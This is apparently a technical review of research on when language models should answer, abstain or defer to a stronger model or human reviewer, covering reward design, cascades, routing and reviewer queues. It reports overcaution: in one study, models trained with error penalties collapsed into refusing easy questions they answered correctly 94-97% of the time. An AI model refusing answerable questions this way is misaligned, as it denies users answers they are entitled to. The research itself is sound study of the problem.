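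Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard factual questions, with the model using its first token to choose between answering and refusing. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering across 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When forced to answer them, it still got 94% to 97% right. In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed into refusing just as quickly and took about 6,000 steps to recover.

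They also show that dividing by the standard deviation can change the penalty's effect. Suppose a group of five has four deferrals and one wrong answer. The wrong answer's advantage is −2 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. For a model that seldom answers, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the learned threshold moves to 50%. An operator who set a penalty of 4.5, which should require 82% confidence, would train the model to answer questions on which it is right only 60% of the time.

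These experiments used question mixtures built to meet the theory's conditions. Collapse doesn't always follow when answering everything loses points. The figures in the TAPS paper imply that the untrained Qwen2.5-7B was right on only about a fifth of PopQA, so answering everything would have scored well below zero, yet TruthRL didn't collapse there and settled at about 20% coverage. How far a free-form "I don't know" behaves like a single refusal token is also untested.

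Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying the confidence threshold only when the model is in use. The confidence reward is 1 − (Y − s)², where s is the reported confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Used alone, this reward can favor a less accurate model. A calibrated model that is right 30% of the time scores 0.79 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% confidence scores 1. Training therefore needs a separate reward for right answers, with more weight than the confidence reward.

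### A learned selector and four kinds of reinforcement learning

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tests both designs on one model, Qwen3-14B, with three training runs of each version. The researchers tested at thresholds of 65% and 85%, which they had not used when training the model to defer. The simplest method was a filter on the model's own P(True), calibrated on 500 questions. A second filter used a learned selector, a small set of weights added to the model. The researchers trained these weights on four candidate answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions to predict which candidates were right.

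| Method on TriviaQA | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Score per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prompted with the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Both filters used the same candidate answers, so the selector's gain came entirely from choosing better among them. Nearly all the extra coverage came at the 85% threshold, where the P(True) filter released two of 2,000 answers and the selector released 20.9%. At the 65% threshold, coverage hardly changed, but the error rate fell from 23.0% to 16.2%.

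The selector did less well on NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google. It scored −0.012 per question, better than the P(True) filter's −0.031 but worse than the 0 for always abstaining. It ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, but the researchers had calibrated it on TriviaQA. At the 85% threshold, 33.8% of its released answers were wrong, when at most 15% should have been.

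Some of those errors were grading mistakes. For the main results, an automatic grader accepted an answer only if it exactly matched a listed reference answer. A person using ChatGPT for help reviewed 150 responses, a small part of the test, and found that 40 the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades left the selector's lead on TriviaQA almost unchanged and raised its NQ-Open score to −0.004, too close to zero to say whether answering was worthwhile.

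The four reinforcement-learning versions differed in how many responses they compared at once, whether each question appeared with one threshold or three, and whether the penalty varied with the stated threshold. None of these changes had a consistent effect across the three runs. All four versions scored far better than the prompted model but below the simple P(True) filter. They also hardly responded to the threshold. Raising it from 65% to 85% lowered coverage by 2.0 points in the version with a varying penalty and by 2.2 points in the version with a fixed penalty, so varying the penalty did not make the model more responsive to the threshold.

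The way the reward is calculated may explain this. At a threshold of 65%, a right answer earns 0.35 and a wrong one −0.65. At 85%, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. The difference is 1 in both cases, and training subtracts the group's average, so a group with no deferrals gives the same signal at both thresholds. The model can learn about the penalty only from groups that mix answers and deferrals. Each version also trained on just 504 questions, so the study is weak evidence about what a longer run could achieve.

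### Training the confidence score

The two designs can be combined by training the model to produce a better confidence score and leaving the threshold outside it. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, reward a model for ranking its answers well. The model states a confidence with each answer, and the method sorts a large batch of answers by that number. Each rank has a weight, which is larger for more confident answers. A right answer gains the weight for its rank, and a wrong answer loses it. In a batch of five, the weights run from 0.20 for the least confident answer to 2.28 for the most confident, so the model loses the most when its most confident answer is wrong.

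They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require several facts. At 50% coverage, its accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 50.4% after training for calibration and 41.8% after training for accuracy alone. Its calibration error was much worse than that of the calibration-trained model (0.24 against 0.05), another case in which a model ranked its answers better but was less well calibrated.

A better ranking may still leave few answers that are safe to release. The model was right a little under 60% of the time on medical exam questions, which the training had not covered. The researchers chose a confidence threshold to reach 75% accuracy. The model then answered only 3% of the questions, about 38 of 1,273, and got 78.9% of those right. That is too few answers to confirm that it meets the target, and the threshold could not be made stricter because it was already at the maximum confidence of 1.

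### The case for training the decision

The best argument for training comes from Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They also found that simple rewards were fragile. In a maze with an easy safe exit, an agent that earned 0.3 or more for taking the exit soon took it every time, and one that earned 0.1 almost never did. Their remedy changes what the training maximises. If r is the reward for deferring, the new objective is

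(1 − r) × log P(right) + r × log(1 − P(wrong)).

Under the ordinary reward, rare right answers have almost no influence on training. The logarithm divides their effect by how often they occur, so it doesn't fade as they become rarer. If a group of eight responses has one right answer, five deferrals and two errors, and r is 0.4, the right answer counts ten times as much as a deferral, compared with 2.5 times under the ordinary reward.

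The new objective also changes the policy that training aims for. The best policy depends on q, the probability that an attempt succeeds. The model should always attempt a question when q is at least r, as the break-even rule requires, but it should also attempt the others with probability (1 − r)/(1 − q). At r = 0.8, for example, it should attempt 40% of the questions on which its chance of success is one half.

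On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 points. At most about 18% of problems got a right answer, so at most about two thirds of the released answers were right. That is a large improvement, but it falls short of the 80% accuracy that a deferral reward of 0.8 requires, and deferring on every problem would have scored slightly higher under that reward.

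Arora and colleagues also made this model's caution adjustable by training it with five rewards, each paired with its own instruction, so that one set of weights offers five levels of caution, from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses. With base models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than a model trained for calibrated confidence and combined with a confidence threshold. This doesn't settle whether the adjustable model would beat a probe on a model trained purely for accuracy, as in TAPS, because the calibration-trained model is a different starting point.

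Trained deferral also requires no second component, and the model can use its own reasoning to decide whether to answer. When a model trained only for accuracy got stuck, its reasoning often ended in a guess. After being trained to defer, the model noted in similar passages that it lacked a technique or had found a contradiction, and ended with "I don't know". A filter can use such reasoning too, but only after the model has finished.

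The timing of deferral matters most when a model acts instead of just answering. If an agent has already overwritten a database, withholding its final message does not undo the damage. Arora and colleagues tested this with Minesweeper, in which a model makes a series of irreversible moves. Training the model to stop when it was likely to fail reduced its errors and increased the number of games it completed successfully.

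## What happens to deferred cases

A gate can keep wrong answers from users, but any additional right answers have to come from the recipient. Let c be the coverage, A the accuracy of the released answers and r the recipient's accuracy on the deferred cases. Then

system accuracy = c × A + (1 − c) × r.

If the model in the worked example answers the top two confidence groups and passes the other 60 questions to a recipient that gets 70% of them right, the model gets 36 right and the recipient gets 42 right. Together they answer 78 of the 100 questions correctly, compared with 66 under forced commitment.

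The model would have got 30 of those 60 questions right by itself. If q is the model's accuracy on the deferred cases, the gain over forced commitment is

gain = (1 − c) × (r − q),

which here is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 12 percentage points. The gain vanishes if the recipient is right only 50% of the time, and a recipient that is right 40% of the time would lower the system's accuracy to 60%. The recipient's general accuracy appears in neither formula. A recipient that got the other 40 questions all right but only 27 of these 60 would be more accurate than the model overall (67% against 66%), yet deferring to it would lower the system's accuracy to 63%.

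Consulting the recipient also takes time and money. Suppose each consultation costs k points, on the scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses L. Deferring a case then beats answering it by

(1 + L) × (recipient's chance of being right − model's chance) − k.

With L = 0 and k = 0.1, the recipient is worth consulting only if its chance of being right is more than 10 percentage points higher than the model's. A recipient that is right 70% of the time in every group would be worth consulting only on the two lowest groups. On the middle group it does no better than the model, so each consultation there loses 0.1 points.

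### Why low confidence can be the wrong signal

Few recipients are equally accurate on every kind of question. Suppose the recipient's 42 right answers break down like this:

| Group | Model right, of 20 | Recipient right, of 20 | Right answers gained by deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 14 | 19 | 5 |
| Low | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Lowest | 6 | 8 | 2 |

If the recipient has time for only 20 questions, sending the ones the model is least confident about gains 2 right answers, while sending the middle group gains 5. Both the model and the recipient do worst on the lowest-confidence group.

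*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best rule for two classifiers is to defer when the second one's chance of being right exceeds the first one's by more than a penalty for running it. Deferring when the first model's confidence is low gives an equally good trade-off between accuracy and use of the second model if the second model's advantage grows as that confidence falls. This always holds when the second model is equally accurate on every question. In many ordinary classification tasks, deferring by confidence came close to the best rule.

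Confidence-based deferral did much worse in three settings. In one, the second model specialised in part of the data, and deferral did worse because the first model kept sending it cases outside its specialty. In another, the labels were noisy, so some cases had no predictable answer and the larger model did no better than chance on those cases. In the third, the data changed after training.

The remedy was to run both models on a set of training cases and train a small extra model to predict the difference between them. In use, the extra model makes this prediction without running the second model, because running it on every case would defeat the purpose of deferring selectively. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) similarly bases each deferral on confidence estimates for both the current model and the next one.

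Methods that train the choice of who should answer go by the name "learning to defer". Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Query Allocation in Extractive QA with LLMs*, apply one to questions whose answer is an exact phrase in a passage. For each possible recipient, the method estimates

expected cost = α × (chance of an error) + β,

where α sets how much that recipient's errors matter and β is the price of consulting it. The question goes to whichever model or person has the lowest expected cost. With a single recipient that never makes mistakes, the rule becomes Chow's: defer when the model's chance of error is above β.

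Unlike abstention, this method chooses who answers a question, as well as whether the model does. It can also send a question to the best recipient without first running a series of models. On three question-answering datasets, it gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than earlier routing rules. However, the operator needs graded answers from every recipient and probably has to retrain the rule whenever a recipient changes.

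### Stronger models as recipients

In a cascade, a small model handles every question first and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. If the small model costs a fifth as much to run as the large one, the cascade saves money only when it defers fewer than 80% of questions. Deferring every question costs 1.2 times as much as using the large model alone.

*I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method called Gatekeeper that prepares a small model for this role. The training makes the model more confident when its prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, it pushes the probabilities of all the options towards equality, which lowers the model's confidence. A weight sets the balance between these two effects.

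Gatekeeper measures a cascade by how much of the possible improvement over random deferral it achieves, averaged over all deferral rates. When Google's Gemma 2B passed questions to Gemma 7B, Gatekeeper improved this measure by a factor of 7 on ARC-Easy and 10 on ARC-Challenge, two sets of science questions. Prompts that told the small model to be less confident, or to answer "N" when unsure, made no meaningful difference.

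The factors of 7 and 10 are large partly because the untuned model started from a very low score. The measure cannot go above 1, so the untuned model achieved at most about a tenth of the possible improvement on ARC-Challenge. The settings that improved deferral most also made the small model less accurate. Because the measure compares each cascade with random deferral from the same small model, it can rise even when the whole system gets worse. System accuracy at the planned deferral rate is therefore a better basis for choosing a setting.

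A cascade for free text needs a deferral score that works when many different outputs are acceptable. Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, in *Training-Free Semantic Deferrals for Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, compare the outputs of several models and defer when the outputs differ in meaning. This method was a better guide to when to defer than token-level confidence across translation, summarisation and two kinds of question answering.

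Operators often choose the cheapest arrangement of models that stays within their limits on errors and coverage. Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, tested this practice on recorded results from 19 families of tasks. The cheapest arrangement that passed a test on fresh data later broke a limit in 32.2% of deployments, more often by answering too few questions than by making too many errors. Requiring a margin of at least 10 percentage points on both limits cut the failure rate to 1.8%, and an arrangement that met this requirement was available 86% of the time.

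### Longer reasoning and retrieval

Deferred cases can also go to a model that spends longer on the question. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) studied this in the video game Doom. Small models that choose a command in a single step passed their least confident choices to Qwen3.6-35B, which reasoned before answering. Accuracy here means agreement with a rule-based program that supplied the correct answers to the 600 test questions.

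| First model | AUROC | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with 30% deferred | Difference from random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base | 0.89 | 56% | 75% | +15 points |
| Laya-v3 | 0.87 | 59% | 72% | +11 |
| Laya, typed-decisions | 0.77 | 59% | 67% | +5 |
| Kev 9B | 0.61 | 60% | 62% | −1 |
| Strands Decider | 0.60 | 59% | 60% | −2 |
| doomGemma | 0.86 | 86% | 84% | +3 |

The first five models were almost equally accurate, but the benefit of deferring by confidence ranged from 15 points to nothing, in line with their AUROC. For Kev 9B and Strands Decider, it was no better than deferring at random. Bailo chose the base Laya model and the 30% rate on the same questions used to measure the benefit, which inflates the result. Choosing on half the games and testing on the other half gave a gain over random deferral of 13 points, or 8 points when the options appeared in shuffled order.

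doomGemma had informative confidence too, but the recipient was right on only 69% of all the questions, compared with doomGemma's 86%. Even on the cases where doomGemma was least confident, the recipient did slightly worse, so deferring lowered accuracy.

A recipient can still help even if it is less accurate overall. Google's Gemma 4 answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 56% for the base Laya, but passing it 30% of Laya's questions raised the combined accuracy to 67%. On those questions, Gemma must have been right about 37 percentage points more often than Laya.

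Qwen3.6's reasoning accounted for about half of the benefit. When it answered without reasoning, the base Laya's gain over random deferral fell from 15 points to 7. Qwen3.6 then shared Laya's bias towards picking up items, so it tended to repeat Laya's mistakes.

In these results, the recipient had unlimited time. In a game that kept running while the reasoner thought, the small model chose a command every half second, but most versions of the reasoner took a median of 9 to 29 seconds per thought, so the situation had often changed by the time a plan arrived. No version reached the exit, and the player covered as much of the map with a fixed instruction to explore whenever confidence or progress dropped as it did with the reasoner's plans. The player died more often under the fixed instruction, but each version played only three games, so the difference could be chance.

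A system may also have several options for each question. In *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared controllers that could answer, retrieve evidence, defer to a larger model or abstain. The simplest took the same action on every input. Another sorted inputs into a few groups and chose an action for each group. The most detailed chose an action for each input separately. The researchers scored each controller with a loss that adds together its errors, the riskiness of its outputs and a small penalty for running costs, so lower is better.

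| Benchmark | Examples | Same action always | Action per group | Action per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.8970 |
| A-OKVQA (questions about images) | 1,145 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | 0.3805 |
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 203 | 0.7520 | 0.7195 | 0.7546 |

On SMS-Spam, a different action would have helped with only 0.9% of the messages, so there was little to gain. On FOLIO, the controller that chose an action separately for each input did worse than always taking the same action, probably because 203 examples were too few to learn from. It needed about 1,900 according to the paper's formula. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin by which the score's AUROC exceeds the break-even level, so halving the margin quadruples it.

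The theory predicted the winner on all four benchmarks, although Jiang and colleagues calculated its inputs from the test data. On the image benchmarks, "retrieving" was a two-step pass by the same small model, so the results provide little evidence about searching a collection of documents.

In a further test, on questions about text in images, giving a controller extra information helped more than refining its rule. A controller that relied on text-recognition software whenever the software was confident had a loss of 0.821, compared with 0.845 for the best of the controllers without that information.

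### A second threshold for giving up

With one threshold, every doubtful case goes to the recipient, including those the recipient will probably get wrong. A second, lower threshold separates the cases worth escalating from those where the system should give no answer:

- at or above the upper threshold, release the answer
- between the two, pass the case on
- below the lower threshold, abstain.

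Suppose the recipient in the table of confidence groups above is also right 95% of the time on the top two groups, and that scoring deducts 3 points for each error and 0.5 for each consultation. The system scores 24 by answering the top two groups itself, as before. Escalating the middle group yields 19 right answers and one error, and deducts 10 points for consultations, so the total rises by 6 to 30. Escalating the two lowest groups as well would lower the total to −18, so the system should abstain on those 40 questions.

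*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) tested cascades in which every model has both thresholds except the last, which has only the lower one because there is no later model to pass a case to. The large model tends to do badly on the same questions as the small one, so very low confidence from the small model can predict that the large model would abstain too. Suppose the large model would abstain on 30% of questions, and the small model identifies a fifth of those but wrongly abstains on another 1.5% of all questions. The system then skips the large model on 7.5% of questions. If the small model costs a tenth as much, this saves 6.75% of the running cost and raises the abstention rate from 30% to 31.5%.

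Across six benchmarks, early abstention reduced costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0% on average, but increased abstentions by 4.1%. A combined loss covering all three fell by only 2.2%. The benefit was greatest when the last model was very expensive and users didn't much mind getting no answer. On TriviaQA, several of the cascades did slightly better when only the last model could abstain.

Cases in the lowest confidence band can also go to a person. In *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025), Llama 3.1 405B, a large but fairly fast model, answered hard mathematics problems when its P(True) was high, passed them to a slower reasoning model when it was moderate, and sent them directly to a human expert when it was low. With DeepSeek R1 as the reasoning model, response times fell by 37% when Llama either answered or sent to the expert 60% of the problems. Accuracy, averaged over deferral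 rates from 0% to 20%, fell from 96% to 91%, so the error rate more than doubled.

The percentage of time saved was smaller than the percentage of problems Llama handled, because Llama kept the easy problems, which the reasoning model would have solved quickly. The deferred problems took the reasoning model longer than average.

### Reviewers with limited time

Zellinger and Thomson also tested a simpler system, with a reasoning model and a person but no Llama. It deferred the problems on which the reasoning model had written the most. For Qwen3 235B, deferring 7.5% of problems cut the error rate on the remaining problems from about 3% to 1%. Deferring by output length also helped DeepSeek R1 but not OpenAI's o3.

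The paper assumes that the expert answers instantly and never makes a mistake. Its figures imply that Qwen3 would have got about three quarters of the deferred problems right, though this estimate is rough because the test had only 500 problems, with about 14 errors in all. By the gain formula, a person who solved fewer of the deferred problems than Qwen3 would make the whole system less accurate, and these problems are the hardest in an already difficult set.

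Real reviewers also have queues. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the threshold should then depend on how many cases are already waiting. In their setup, the loss from deferring a case is the loss assigned to the review itself plus the loss from the extra waiting it causes. If an error counts as a loss of 1, the system should defer when the model's accuracy at the case's confidence level is below 1 minus the loss from deferring, as in Chow's rule.

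Suppose a review carries a penalty of 0.1, each round of waiting adds 0.01, and the reviewer finishes a case every two rounds on average. For the last question of the day, the threshold is 89% if no other cases are waiting. If 19 cases are ahead of it, the question would wait about 39 rounds, and the threshold drops to 51%. For earlier questions, the calculation also has to include the delays that deferring them would cause to questions that haven't arrived yet.

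The system starts with no data on how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and learns this only from the cases that reviewers check. If a few lucky results make the model look reliable, the system stops deferring those cases and gets no more reviews that could correct its estimate. The method therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of accuracy, so it defers more until it has enough evidence. In a test on medical exam questions, accounting for the review queue greatly reduced costs when reviewers were slow, and made no difference when they finished every case before the next one arrived.

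*Confidently Wrong* (2026) compares ways of choosing which answers to financial questions to review when there isn't time to check them all. Reviewing the 20% of answers selected by scores based on the model's output caught 7% to 25% of the confident errors, often less than the 20% that random selection would catch. Selecting the same share with probes of the model's internal activations caught 26% to 40%.

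Even a perfect estimate of which answers are wrong wouldn't show whether a reviewer can fix them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking answers by the chance of an error, its impact, the reviewer's ability to correct it and the cost of the review. In its test, this ranking caught about as many errors as ranking by risk alone but left less harm that a reviewer could have prevented. The result depends on the paper's own assumptions about which types of error reviewers can fix.

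### How people respond to a deferral

Two experiments suggest that people decide differently than usual when they receive a deferred case, yet designers often estimate r from people's past decisions.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021), a model judged whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal, and deferred on about 1% of them. It was right on 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of photographs in general, but when 198 online participants looked at 80 of the deferred ones, they were right on only 58.4%. The participants were not the original volunteers, and the sample was balanced so that the model was right on exactly half, but the gap still shows that a person's general accuracy can be a very misleading estimate of r.

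Telling participants that the model had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing them the model's prediction lowered their accuracy. On photographs the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with about 51% in the other conditions. A system that defers to a person should therefore probably hide its own answer, at least until the person has made a judgment.

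In medicine, the deferral message itself seemed to cause a problem. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients in written cases of acute breathing failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The model gave a prediction for each condition, and in one version it replaced its wrong predictions with "the model defers to you". The table covers the conditions the model got wrong, plus a few for which the system withheld a correct prediction.

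| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment but did not get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment. They may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or they may have thought more readily of the conditions for which they could see a prediction. The wildlife experiment had only one question per photograph, so there were no other predictions to draw attention away.

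The overall difference between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Every clinician saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain some of the rise. The experiment also made the gate look better than it would in practice, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real confidence score would let some wrong predictions through.

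Experience with decision-support software may help. Among clinicians who had used it before, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points when the model deferred, compared with 13 points among those who had not. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so the difference may have other causes.
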